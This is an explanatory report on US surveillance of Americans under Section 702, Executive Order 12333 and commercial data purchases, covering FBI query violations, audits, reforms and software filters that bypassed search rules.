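ODNI publishes a yearly count of NSA reports that draw on Section 702 and refer to a U.S. person. There were 4,043 in 2025, about the same as in 2023, though the number that openly named a U.S. person rose from 1,243 to 2,000. These figures cover only what the NSA passed on to other agencies, which is a tiny part of what it holds. They also count American companies as U.S. persons and include some references that came from other kinds of surveillance, because the NSA's records don't always show the source.

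### How does the number grow with the number of targets?

Simple arithmetic shows what an official count would depend on. Suppose there are 100 targets and each is in touch with three Americans on average. That makes 300 pairs of a target and an American. If each of those Americans is in touch with 1.5 targets on average, there are 200 Americans. In general:

Americans affected = targets × Americans per target ÷ targets per affected American

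No agency has published the last two quantities. The table uses 1.25 targets per affected American and three values for the number of Americans per target. These values, and the million targets in the last column, are invented for illustration.

| Assumed Americans per target | 129,080 targets (2017) | 349,823 targets (2025) | 1 million targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21,000 | 56,000 | 160,000 |
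| 1 | 103,000 | 280,000 | 800,000 |
| 5 | 516,000 | 1.4 million | 4 million |

If contact rates stayed the same, the number of Americans would have grown about 2.7 times between 2017 and 2025, in proportion to the number of targets. But the rates may have changed. New targets who know the same people as existing ones add fewer Americans than the table suggests, and new targets of a different kind could add more. A foreign general may write to no Americans, for example, while a shipping agent may write to hundreds, and a few such agents can raise the average.

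The calculation covers one year and counts only people in direct contact with a target. Agencies generally keep unreviewed messages for about five years, so the number of Americans in the database at any moment should be well above the one-year figure. Counting Americans who are only mentioned in messages would raise the number further.

Just Security is only partly right to warn that AI could help the NSA select many more targets and that the resulting growth in Americans' data might never come to light. ODNI's yearly target count would show the increase in targets, but not the number of Americans per target, which makes a 25-fold difference in this table.

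### What do the agencies say in defence?

Intelligence officials reply that any surveillance of foreigners also picks up the communications of people those foreigners talk to, just as a police wiretap records a suspect's calls with people who aren't suspects. They argue that an agency that had to discard every message involving an American would lose the messages that matter most for safety at home.

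The standard example is Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was using Section 702 to monitor an email address that an al-Qaeda courier used in Pakistan. It intercepted a message from an unknown person in the United States who urgently wanted advice on making explosives, and passed it to the FBI, which identified Zazi in Colorado. Nobody had been looking for him, and the NSA would have missed the plot if it had been barred from collecting messages to or from people in the United States.

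Supporters also point to the programme's general value. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) cites a government figure that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. Savage and Barnes (2026) reported that, as this year's renewal deadline approached, the CIA declassified its use of the programme in two cases, one concerning a Taylor Swift concert and the other a Mexican drug cartel. This is evidence that surveillance of foreigners is useful, but it is weaker evidence for the value of Americans' messages in particular, since the concert plot, for instance, was in Vienna.

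The comparison with a wiretap is fair about how collection works, but it omits that a judge approves each wiretap and not each Section 702 target. The Zazi case, which is often cited, strongly supports letting the NSA collect and read a target's mail even when an American wrote some of it. But because the NSA found Zazi by reading the target's current mail, the case doesn't show that agencies need to search years of stored messages for a chosen American or have a model profile everyone who ever wrote to a target. Most critics in Congress accept incidental collection but want agencies to get a warrant for what they do with the messages afterward.

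### Bulk collection under Executive Order 12333

The rules under Executive Order 12333 let agencies collect data without a target "when necessary due to technical or operational considerations", as quoted by Just Security. An agency can copy everything that passes through a cable or telephone network and look through it later.

The clearest known case is SOMALGET, an NSA programme that recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the audio for 30 days. The recordings would have included American tourists' calls home and the voices of the people who answered. The CIA has also run bulk programmes that collected Americans' financial records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the CIA's use of financial data against the Islamic State under Executive Order 12333.

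Agencies that target foreigners can collect Americans' data even when those Americans have no contact with a foreigner. Internet companies store and move data around the world, so a message between two people in Ohio can pass through a data centre in Europe. According to Just Security, agencies' bulk collection has included all the data crossing a foreign data centre.

No one has published a figure for how many Americans this affects. ODNI's statistics on targets and searches cover FISA, not the executive order. The calculation above can't be adapted either, because there is no list of targets to start from. Just Security considers it "almost certain" that the order yields far more data than Section 702. This is a reasonable inference from the method, since copying a whole country's calls produces more data than following chosen phones. But the order may not yield more data about Americans,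 because most calls in a foreign country involve no Americans, and a store that is emptied every 30 days holds much less than one that keeps messages for years. Most of the known examples come from documents that Snowden leaked in 2013, and the public can't tell which programmes are still running.

The executive branch limits its own surveillance through Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022. The order protects people of every nationality. It requires agencies to prefer targeted collection and lets them use bulk data only for listed purposes, such as countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks. According to ODNI, the PCLOB found in September 2025 that the agencies had updated their policies to comply, though that finding was about written policies. A president could revoke the order at any time. No court approves the procedures for bulk collection abroad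 or receives reports when someone breaks them.

A company rule that forbids customers from targeting Americans also does little to restrict bulk collection, because bulk collection doesn't target anyone.

### Data bought from brokers

Data brokers gather records from phone apps, advertisers and internet companies, and sell them to almost anyone. An agency can buy these records without a court order or a specific target, even if the Americans in them have never communicated with a foreigner. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence arm, told Congress in January 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data sold on the open market.

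The same memo is a rare account of how an agency handles such data. The agency was buying phone-location records from around the world and moving those from the United States into a separate database. Staff needed special permission to search that database, which the agency had granted five times in two and a half years. A separation like this is feasible because location records show where a phone is, but for the same reason it would not protect an American abroad.

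Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, asked a panel of advisers to review data purchases across all the intelligence agencies. The panel finished its report in January 2022, and ODNI released it in June 2023. It found that the data on sale covered nearly everyone, and that much of it was as sensitive as information the government could once get only through a targeted search or wiretap. Buyers could often identify people in records sold without names. The panel also found that the agencies did not know what they had bought, and its first recommendation was to make an inventory. So in 2022, at least, outsiders couldn't learn how much data the agencies were buying, because the government had no total.

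In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden published a letter in which the NSA's director, Paul Nakasone, confirmed that the agency buys "netflow" records. These records, which security staff use to trace hackers, show which computers connected to each other and when, but not what anyone wrote. Some of the records the NSA bought were of connections with both ends inside the United States. Nakasone wrote that the agency did not buy location data from phones known to be in the country.

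Although Section 702 bars the NSA from knowingly collecting a message between two people in Ohio, the agency can buy netflow records showing that their computers were in contact. These records are much less revealing than an email, but a list of the websites someone visits can still indicate an illness or a religion.

The main published rules are in a policy framework for commercial data that ODNI issued in May 2024. It directs agencies to weigh the privacy risks before they acquire sensitive data about Americans, to document what they acquire, and to restrict access to it. It does not require a warrant, and a later director can rewrite it. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never took it up. Privacy advocates in both parties tried again during this year's fight over Section 702, while the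 Trump administration wanted the law extended without changes, Savage and Barnes reported. Congress has not passed that proposal either.

Incidental collection is a weaker defence when an agency buys data. Nobody can monitor a courier in Pakistan without also collecting what Americans write to him, but an agency that buys a data set full of Americans has chosen to collect their data. The purchase counts as foreign intelligence only because of how the agency intends to use the data, so a contract clause on purchased data, like the one OpenAI announced, can matter more than a ban on targeting.

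### The meaning of "foreign" can widen

The number of Americans whose data is collected also depends on which foreigners agencies may target, and Congress can change that. In 2024 Congress added the drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence, and the government then asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve a certification devoted to it. The court refused on 20 February 2025. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued that March on the three older certifications, explains the refusal at length.

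Two of the older certifications cover information about foreign powers and their agents. A drug target needs no connection to either, and the government said that some of its intended targets had none. The court accepted that the information sought "need only bear on, or have some relation to" the country's ability to protect itself against the drug trade, so "more minor actors" could become targets. One hypothetical target is a freight clerk in Mexico who books containers for hundreds of American importers, including one container that carries chemicals for making fentanyl.

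The court thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages collected would not be foreign intelligence, and that many of those might concern Americans. It also expected the collection to produce more evidence of ordinary drug crime than the other certifications do. The FBI would not be able to search the raw data, but the NSA and CIA could pass such evidence to it and to other law enforcement agencies.

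Even so, the court did not object to the breadth of the collection. It called the government's interest in fighting drug trafficking "compelling" and found the rules for choosing targets adequate. But it found the NSA's and CIA's rules for handling and searching the messages afterwards deficient. Those rules did not state the stricter test for information about Americans, which must be necessary to protect against a threat, not merely related to one. The government argued that the rules included the test by referring to the statute, and that its staff knew the difference. The court replied that because the agencies were collecting so much irrelevant material about Americans, the rules had to state the test and explain how to apply it. Without that, the court found, they violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment.

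The government rewrote the procedures, and the court approved the certification on 9 April. ODNI (2025) later described the defects as "narrow grounds" and stressed that the FBI gives only technical help and receives none of the data for its own investigations. "Narrow" is a fair description legally, since new wording fixed the problem in under two months. But the wider collection still went ahead, which affects Americans who deal with the new targets.

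The procedures for the three older certifications were equally vague about the stricter test for Americans. The court allowed them in March because it expected surveillance of the targets under those certifications to collect far less information about Americans that would fail the test.

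## Have rules on searching for Americans worked?

An agency that already holds the Ohio woman's emails to Istanbul can look for them without a warrant, so her main protection is a set of rules about who may search the data and why. The FBI broke those rules on a large scale from about 2016 to 2021. Its record then improved sharply, at least for the searches it logs. The fullest account is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered when it passed RISAA in April 2024. (The inspector general is the Justice Department's internal watchdog.)

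### What makes a search lawful?

With narrow exceptions, every query of raw Section 702 data must meet a standard with three parts:

- purpose: the person searching must be trying to retrieve foreign intelligence;
- justification: that person must have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to retrieve it;
- design: the search must avoid bringing up other information unnecessarily.

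Suppose an FBI agent learns that the man in Istanbul asked the woman in Ohio to ship him restricted electronics. A search on her email address for the months in question would probably pass. If the agent searched because she was a troublesome neighbour, the search would fail the purpose requirement. If the only known fact was that she once went to Turkey on holiday, it would fail the justification requirement. A search on her surname alone would probably fail the design requirement.

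This standard is much easier to meet than the one for a warrant. No judge reviews the facts, and nobody has to suspect the woman of anything. An agent may search to protect her, for instance to learn whether foreign hackers are targeting her company.

An FBI agent searching for a U.S. person must give written reasons, get approval and label the search term as a U.S. person's. RISAA allows either a supervisor or an attorney to approve the search, but in October 2025 the FBI was still accepting approval only from attorneys. If the person is a journalist, an elected official, a candidate or a prominent member of a political organisation, the FBI's deputy director must also approve. An attorney must approve every "batch job", which runs many search terms at once on a single justification. Agents can skip some of these approvals when a life is at risk.

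NSA lawyers approve U.S.-person terms for content searches in advance, and the Justice Department later reviews every approval while ODNI reviews a sample, according to ODNI (2026). The Justice Department reviews each U.S.-person query at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, but not at the NSA, where analysts can use an approved term repeatedly. A good reason for approving a term in January may no longer exist when an analyst uses it in June. The inspector general's compliance figures cover only the FBI, so they don't show how well the NSA follows its rules.

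### Violations from 2016 to 2021

In the first years after Congress passed Section 702, Justice Department audits found no significant problems with FBI searches. From about 2016, the audit lawyers in the department's National Security Division saw a growing number of improper searches. They traced many to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard for searches. FBI staff were running batch searches to vet whole groups of people for damaging information, without a reason to expect foreign intelligence about each person. In March 2017, for example, the bureau ran searches using more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and computer systems.

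In October 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as implemented, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It cited the large number of unjustified searches and the lack of written reasons, which the other three agencies already required for U.S.-person queries. The FBI was also not recording which of its search terms belonged to Americans, although Congress had required such a record earlier that year. The government appealed, and in July 2019 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears such appeals, held that the FBI had to keep the record.

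The FBI then began asking staff to label U.S.-person search terms and give a reason before reading the results. But staff could pick the reason from a drop-down list, so it was easy to comply without thinking about the facts.

The violations continued. The inspector general lists improper searches for people arrested during the protests and unrest of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress. Some of these people were suspected of crimes, but the staff searching for them had no specific facts suggesting that Section 702 data would contain foreign intelligence or evidence about them. According to the surveillance court's April 2022 opinion, there were more than 278,000 improper searches in total, most of them from 2020 and early 2021.

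The FBI also ignored a rule that came close to a warrant requirement. From 2018, it needed a court order before reading the results of certain searches done only to find evidence of a crime. By September 2021, the FBI had never asked for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations. When the department told the surveillance court that the FBI had made no such searches on Americans in three months, the court replied that this "strains credulity". The rule depended on agents recognising and admitting the purpose of their searches, so they could easily break it without anyone noticing.

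### Which reforms changed what agents did?

Of the measures tried, a change in the software's default setting has the best evidence of working. Until mid-2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. The designers wanted to make sure nobody missed a threat, but as a result many agents broke the rules without knowing they were searching the data. In June and August 2021, the FBI reversed the setting in its two main systems, so users had to opt in. U.S.-person queries fell steeply within months, and the surveillance court found that the new setting was the "only apparent explanation".

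Requiring an attorney's approval for batch jobs also seems to have worked. The FBI began requiring it for jobs of 100 or more queries in June 2021, and for all batch jobs in September 2023. Justice Department lawyers had found tens of thousands of improper queries in batch jobs run from 2019 to 2021. They have found only two that failed the query standard since the rule began to cover every job. Part of the reason is that staff almost stopped running batch jobs. They ran 51 in the spring quarter of 2022, but never more than ten in a quarter between September 2023 and May 2025.

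Written reasons probably helped too, once the FBI dropped its list of ready-made reasons in late 2021 and required staff to use their own words. In September 2023 it began requiring the explanation before the search, because some staff had found ways to read the results without writing one. Among queries that department lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to less than 1 percent in the year after RISAA. But the FBI also introduced new training and other controls in this period, and the inspector general did not try to measure the effect of each.

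Most of the improvement therefore came before RISAA, which turned many existing FBI rules into law. Its main additions were required approval and a Justice Department audit for every U.S.-person query, and the ban on searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

Approval has probably prevented some bad searches. In most of the U.S.-person queries that have since failed the standard, an attorney had approved a proper search but the agent ran it incorrectly. The ban on crime-only searches is harder to assess. The software blocks anyone who selects that purpose, and department lawyers told the inspector general that improper searches of this kind have effectively ended. But an agent can get past the block by giving a different purpose.

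The FBI also introduced formal disciplinary procedures in June 2023. By November 2024 it had decided more than 800 cases under them and found negligence in six. One of the six employees had labelled a search term for an American as foreign to see the results without writing a reason. The FBI referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct over searches on members of the media.

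The inspector general found that staff involved in a violation do not automatically lose access to raw FISA data, and that the FBI sometimes waives the suspension, for example when the violation was a typing error. ODNI's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* overstates the discipline, saying that staff involved in any violation immediately lose access while the FBI reviews the case.

### How many searches for Americans does the FBI run?

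The table gives ODNI's count of the FBI's U.S.-person queries. Each year runs from December to November because the surveillance court ordered quarterly reports on that schedule.

| Year ending in November | U.S.-person queries | Change | Likely main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% | Large batch jobs in one investigation of foreign hackers |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% | First full year of the opt-in setting |
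| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% | Fewer batch jobs; new discipline |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% | RISAA's approval rule; caution among staff |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% | No official explanation |

These figures count all logged U.S.-person queries, proper and improper. Some press accounts have confused them with the 278,000 improper searches. Most of the extra queries in 2021 came from an investigation into foreign hackers' attempts to break into American infrastructure, and the search terms may have belonged to potential victims.

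ODNI has changed its counting method once. It first reported up to 3.4 million queries for 2021, including repeated searches on the same term. In its report on 2022, it began counting each term only once, which lowered the 2021 figure to just under 3 million. The change therefore accounts for very little of the fall that followed. No comparable count exists for the years before 2019, when the FBI began labelling U.S.-person terms.

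The figures still don't show how many Americans the FBI searched for. A woman with two email addresses, a phone number and a passport could account for four search terms, and some terms may belong to companies. If one term in a batch job of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as U.S.-person queries. These practices raise the totals, but the totals also leave out searches that staff made with filtering tools the FBI did not treat as queries.

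The FBI reported the 2025 increase to Congress in a letter of 11 March 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) described it as a rise from 5,518 in December 2024 to 7,413 in November 2025, but each figure is a twelve-month total. The FBI gave no reason in the letter and declined to comment to The Record. ODNI wrote that the number had "slightly increased", which understates a rise of a third, although the total was still far below that of 2023. Batch jobs may explain some of the increase, since the FBI ran 3,486 approved batch queries that year and a few large jobs could have shifted the total a great deal.

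For the first time, ODNI also published some information about why the FBI made these searches. About 3,900 of the 2025 search terms belonged to subjects or targets of FBI investigations, and about 800 were used mainly to protect the person searched for. More than a third of the terms were in neither group. Some of those searches date from December 2024, before the FBI began tracking reasons, and others were tests or cases where the agent was unsure. The rest presumably concerned people who were neither under investigation nor in need of protection, such as contacts of a suspect.

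Meanwhile, the other three agencies have been searching for Americans more. Together they used or approved 3,755 U.S.-person terms for searches that included message content in 2023, 7,845 in 2024 and 7,724 in 2025. They now have slightly more such terms than the FBI, and most of RISAA's search rules don't apply to them. The NSA also made 8,328 U.S.-person queries in 2025 that covered only metadata, such as who contacted whom and when.

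### What did the audits find?

Auditors inside the Justice Department and the FBI have checked queries in several ways:

| Auditor and period | What they checked | Queries | Share improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, April 2020 to March 2021 | Sample of all FISA queries | 2,159 | 18% |
| FBI, July 2021 to March 2022 | Sample of all FISA queries | 558 | 4% |
| Justice Department, April 2024 to April 2025 | Every Section 702 query labelled as a U.S.-person query | 9,089 | 1.4% |
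| Justice Department, May to June 2024 | Random sample of Section 702 queries labelled as foreign | 498 | 0.8% |
| Justice Department, after RISAA to January 2025 | Section 702 queries labelled as foreign, at 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 10,667 | 1.4% |

The two FBI audits included data from traditional FISA surveillance and measured only compliance with the query standard, while the later audits also counted procedural violations. The comparison is therefore rough, but a real improvement is the most plausible explanation for such a large difference. The total of 9,089 is higher than ODNI's count for 2024 or 2025 because it includes repeated searches and covers a different twelve-month period.

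The third audit is the most informative because it was not a sample. Department lawyers found 127 violations, of which 68 failed the query standard. In 37 of those, an agent mistyped a search term, and in 13 the search was too broad, usually because the agent left out a limit the attorney had approved. The agent lacked enough facts to justify the search in only 18. Most of the other violations were searches without an attorney's approval, and nearly half of those happened in the first two months of the new rule.

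A mistyped address can bring up a stranger's messages, so even these errors can affect someone's privacy. But 18 unjustified searches in a year is a small number compared with the 19,000 campaign donors covered by a single search.

FBI staff marked 1,075 of the 9,089 queries as sensitive. That category includes searches on politicians, journalists and religious leaders, but also anything else staff thought headquarters should know about, so fewer than 1,075 were searches on public figures. All of these queries met the standard. The lawyers found nine sensitive queries that lacked the required approval. Seven of them were on the media, and the agent who ran them had not marked them as sensitive. An FBI attorney had approved those seven without reminding the agent to get the deputy director's approval.

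The deputy director's approval appears to have been a serious check in 2024. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the inspector general he had turned down several requests. Another witness recalled two or three refusals, and witnesses said he sometimes sent requests back to be narrowed. The FBI does not track refused requests, so it could not give the inspector general any examples.

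RISAA bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches. Dan Bongino had not been a career FBI employee before he became the bureau's deputy director in March 2025, but the bureau said it had appointed him to a career position, so the ban did not apply. The ban evidently offers little protection against political misuse if an administration can appoint an outsider and classify the job as a career one.

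The audits share some weaknesses. The inspector general relied on the department lawyers' decisions and did not judge any individual query. Those lawyers have no direct access to the FBI's search systems, so they work from logs that the bureau sends each week and ask agents about anything unclear. The audit of every U.S.-person query covers only those that FBI staff labelled as such. In their checks of supposedly foreign queries, the lawyers found 66 that were mislabelled. The inspector general also had only a year of data and declined to conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

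### Do the rules work now?

Intelligence officials emphasise the fall in searches, which was 94 percent between 2022 and 2025 according to ODNI's fact sheet. The surveillance court accepted in April 2024 that such a decline by itself made the FBI's practices less intrusive. That is right, because an agent who doesn't search for the woman in Ohio is less likely to read her emails. But a decline in searches doesn't mean that a larger share of them are justified. The audits are better evidence of whether searches were justified.

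The decline may also include searches that agents should have run. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they feared this was happening and that agents could miss a threat. They blamed the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment, which some staff call "FISA jail". Nobody has studied whether they are right. None of the interviewed employees who run searches said they were reluctant to do so themselves. One medium-sized field office has required a written reason and an attorney's approval for every Section 702 query since June 2023, even those about foreigners, and staff there did not find it a great burden.

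Critics argue that the official figures are incomplete and that the government is checking itself. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) argues that the reported improvement cannot be taken at face value because some searches in 2024 and 2025 were not logged, and that Congress should require a warrant. The totals for those years are too low by an unknown amount, and nobody knows how many of the missing searches were improper. There is stronger evidence that mass searches like the one on campaign donors have ended, because department lawyers review every batch job and the improvement began well before 2024.

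The complaint about self-policing is partly right. Justice Department lawyers, who are independent of the FBI but not of the government, found many of the worst violations and reported them to the surveillance court. Without them, the public would probably not know about the donors. But the FBI took about five years from the first signs of trouble to change its software, even with a court demanding improvement, and most of the effective changes came only after the court or the department's leaders pressed for them.

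Some of this oversight has since weakened. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing also reviewed every U.S.-person query, but its national security unit had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen vacancies. In 2025 the FBI eliminated the post of the assistant director who led the office and moved the office into another division. RISAA's requirement that the Justice Department audit every U.S.-person query was due to end by 20 April 2026. The inspector general urged the department to continue the audits anyway.

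Outsiders have had trouble getting newer evidence. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered the Justice Department to give the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, records of Section 702 violations (Eddington, 2026). According to the Cato Institute (2026), the FBI planned to release only 128 pages in its first batch, in August.

The surveillance court's opinion of 17 March 2026, which reportedly describes continuing violations, is also still classified. In May the administration missed a 15-day deadline that Senate intelligence leaders set for its release, according to Demand Progress' *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026). RISAA allows 180 days to review significant opinions for release, and for this one that period would have ended in mid-September. The government was still withholding it at the end of October, and Laperruque (2026), in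 *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law. The inspector general's review ended in April 2025, so this opinion is probably the best independent evidence of whether the FBI has followed the rules since then.

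## Why did some software tools escape the search rules?

For a time, FBI agents could read a chosen American's messages by picking the person from a menu in a software tool. The search rules apply only to queries, and the bureau did not count this as one, so nobody had to approve, explain or log it. The Justice Department learned of the tool in August 2024. The surveillance court reportedly objected to similar tools at several agencies in its secret opinion of 17 March 2026.

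### The participants filter

In its opinion of 18 March 2025, which the government released with redactions that September, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described the tool as an "advanced filter function" in one of the FBI's systems. A user chose a case file or a target's account from a drop-down menu or a search bar. The system then listed the "participants", the people who had been in contact with the target, and the drop-down version also showed how often each of them appeared. The user could select a participant and read that person's messages.

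Suppose an agent opens the account of the man in Istanbul. His address is foreign, so the agent needs no attorney's approval. The list shows his bank, two cousins and an address in Ohio that appears 40 times. The agent picks the Ohio address and reads the woman's emails. If the agent had searched for the same address in the ordinary search box, the FBI's rules would have required a written reason and approval beforehand, a record of the search term, and an audit afterwards.

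Filtering the man's mailbox by correspondent may not seem like a search, because the agent has already retrieved the mailbox lawfully and picking one name feels like sorting a spreadsheet. A filter can also protect some people's privacy, since the agent no longer has to scroll past the cousins' messages to find the relevant ones.

But on 7 February 2025, lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division told the court that selecting a participant ran a query of raw data, using the participant's account as a query term, rather than just sorting. The FBI's definition of a query, quoted by CERL (a research centre on ethics and the rule of law), doesn't require anyone to type the term, so picking one from a menu counts.

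The division took about six months to reach this conclusion. It "became aware" of the filter in August 2024, four months after RISAA tightened the FBI's search rules, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. In September the court ordered the government to report whether the filter ran queries and, if so, whether they met the requirements. The FBI switched the filter off at the division's direction in early 2025. The bureau has promised that if it decides to turn the filter back on, it will notify the court and explain how the filter will comply.

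It is unclear how long agents had been using the filter before August 2024, how many Americans' messages they read with it, or whether they had good reasons. The division told the court that it did "not presently have access to historical data" to check this, and that it was working with the FBI to find out what records existed. Savage and Barnes reported that there was no way to audit past use, which goes a little further than the court's wording. According to Just Security, the division acknowledged that agents had probably not obtained the required approvals or recorded their reasons.

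### What is known about the March 2026 opinion?

The opinion on the newer tools still appears to be secret, although the law required its release by 13 September (Baratta, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, 2026). In October Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff asked the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the Attorney General, Todd Blanche, to explain the delay and name the officials responsible by 6 November, according to a WIRED report relayed by VPNLab.io (*Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act that month and sued on 24 November after getting no response.

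The administration sent Congress unclassified talking points about the ruling. Savage and Barnes quote them, as does Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*. But most of the detail comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| Question | Administration's talking points | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| What did the judge object to? | "Discrete technical capabilities" that analysts use to process messages | Filters that narrow the results of a search on a foreigner to particular correspondents |
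| Who has these tools? | Agencies with access to Section 702 data, each with its own kind | The NSA, other agencies and the FBI, which has a second tool similar to the one it switched off |
| What did the judge decide? | The proposed approach to the tools "could present deficiencies" | Filtering for an American's messages is a U.S.-person query |
| What must the government do? | Correct the problem or appeal by 16 April | Rebuild the filters or, apparently, stop using them |
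| What did it choose? | It was still deciding | To appeal |

The date of 16 April gives the anonymous account some support. If the court finds that the agencies' procedures break the law, the statute gives the government 30 days to correct them or stop using the authority they cover, and 16 April was exactly 30 days after the ruling. The judge therefore probably found an actual deficiency, although the phrase "could present deficiencies" suggests only a possible one.

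The Justice Department had concluded that the first filter queried the raw data. If Savage and Barnes' source is right, the judge went further and held that an analyst who only narrows the results of an earlier search is also making a query when the aim is to find an American's messages. Agencies could then no longer defend such a tool by saying that it only sorts earlier results. Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm this part of the account.

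Reports of the appeal also rely on anonymous sources, including the person quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026). No outcome appears to be public, so it isn't clear whether the agencies have rebuilt the filters, stopped using them or carried on as before.

Senators who know the classified details disagree about how to describe them. On the Senate floor in April, Wyden said the court had found "serious violations of Americans' constitutional rights". In a June letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) wrote of "serious abuses" and urged them to read his classified letter setting out the findings. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee, accused him of a "long-standing practice of distorting highly classified material in public" and warned of consequences, according to The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the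 NSA’s Biggest Backers* (2026).

Cotton's reported remarks did not identify an error in Wyden's description, and Cotton signed a letter asking for the opinion to be released. Wyden's warnings also deserve weight because of his record. In 2013 he pressed the Director of National Intelligence about the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, months before Edward Snowden revealed it. But the public can't tell whether "abuses" means the court found that analysts looked people up without a proper reason, or that they had proper reasons and the software failed to record them.

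### Automatic searches at the NSA

The filters depended on a person choosing a name. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's 2025 opinion also describes an NSA system, its name redacted, that could automatically search Section 702 data using phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers that the NSA had selected for collection under Executive Order 12333. Nobody confirmed that these searches met the standard for querying that data.

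The executive order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, to include information about the "activities" of any foreign person. A Brazilian footballer's plan to change clubs fits that definition, but it has nothing to do with American security or diplomacy, so a search for it should fail the Section 702 standard.

In September 2024 the court called the government's answers about the system "insufficient" and ordered it to say whether it could suspend the automatic searches. The government, which was still working out whether the searches were lawful, replied that suspension "would significantly degrade" the NSA's ability to produce complete intelligence reports.

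In December the government concluded that they were. It conceded that the executive order's definition was broader than FISA's, but argued that internal policies limited the NSA in practice to targets that met FISA's definition. The court was not fully persuaded, because the government had addressed only whether the searches sought foreign intelligence. The standard also requires specific facts and a suitably narrow search. The judge asked for an explanation covering all three parts by 1 May 2025.

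He also asked whether the system could use Americans' identifiers as search terms. So after months of correspondence, the court still did not know whether the NSA was automatically searching for Americans. It did not order the agency to stop in the meantime, and the government's answer does not appear to be public.

### Automatic marks and a failed deletion

An FBI system had standing alerts that automatically marked intercepted items. These alerts may have run queries, and they also interfered with deletion. The FBI must generally delete unreviewed raw data within five years after the certification used to collect it expires. But its deletion software could treat any mark, including one made by an alert, as a sign that a person had reviewed the item, and keep it longer.

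One alert labelled items as empty to help staff manage their work, but some weren't. An email with no text still shows who wrote to whom, and the system wrongly marked some chats as empty after service providers changed their formats. The FBI had turned this alert off by 22 October 2024, but it can't tell how much data it kept too long, because its records don't distinguish automatic marks from those made by people. The court thought the effect on privacy was probably small, since items marked as empty contain little information.

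The largest failure by volume was a programming mistake. A software update in November 2020 stopped the FBI's system from automatically deleting emails and chats that had no attachments, so the bureau wrongly kept 72,391,011 items, some collected under Section 702 and others under traditional FISA. Staff opened 130,514 of them after the system should have deleted them, and the FBI sent out information from such items 193 times. It has since deleted all but 380, which it was keeping for litigation or until it finished recalling reports based on them.

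### The rules start only when someone sees a search

The FBI's main safeguards all depend on an agent recognising that he is about to run a query on an American. If nobody regards the operation as a query, none of these safeguards applies, and the records do not show that a step was missed.

Justice Department lawyers were checking a list of logged queries, and uses of the filter weren't on it. So the audit results that followed RISAA could be good even though the filter existed.

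Software can escape the search rules even when nobody is trying to evade them. A developer who adds a list of correspondents may only want to save agents time, and an agent who clicks on a name has no reason to think of the querying procedures if nothing in the software refers to them. At the NSA, the searches ran automatically, so no analyst had to consider whether each one met the standard. New software can therefore change how much of an agency's work the rules cover, even if the rules stay the same.

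The failed deletion is different, because the FBI knew what its rule required but the software did not carry it out. The alerts belong partly in each group, because they may have run searches that nobody recognised and they also made unread messages look reviewed.

One of the court's other requirements applies however the NSA found the information, so it does not depend on recognising a search. The NSA requires a human analyst to review Section 702 information before the agency passes it on, and the government must promptly tell the court if it changes that rule or finds that information went out without review. The requirement does not limit what analysts read inside the agency.

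### Did oversight find and correct the errors?

Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel who supports Section 702, called the court's 2026 objection a "sign that the oversight system is working", according to a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald, *Powerful surveillance program faces obstacles as renewal deadline looms*. A fair amount of the record supports him. Justice Department lawyers reported the participants filter to the court, the court demanded answers, and the FBI turned the filter off. In 2025 the judge found the agencies' handling of compliance problems reasonable "in most respects" and approved the programme. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wrote in 2026 that it was too early to assess RISAA fully, but that its changes had helped both privacy and compliance.

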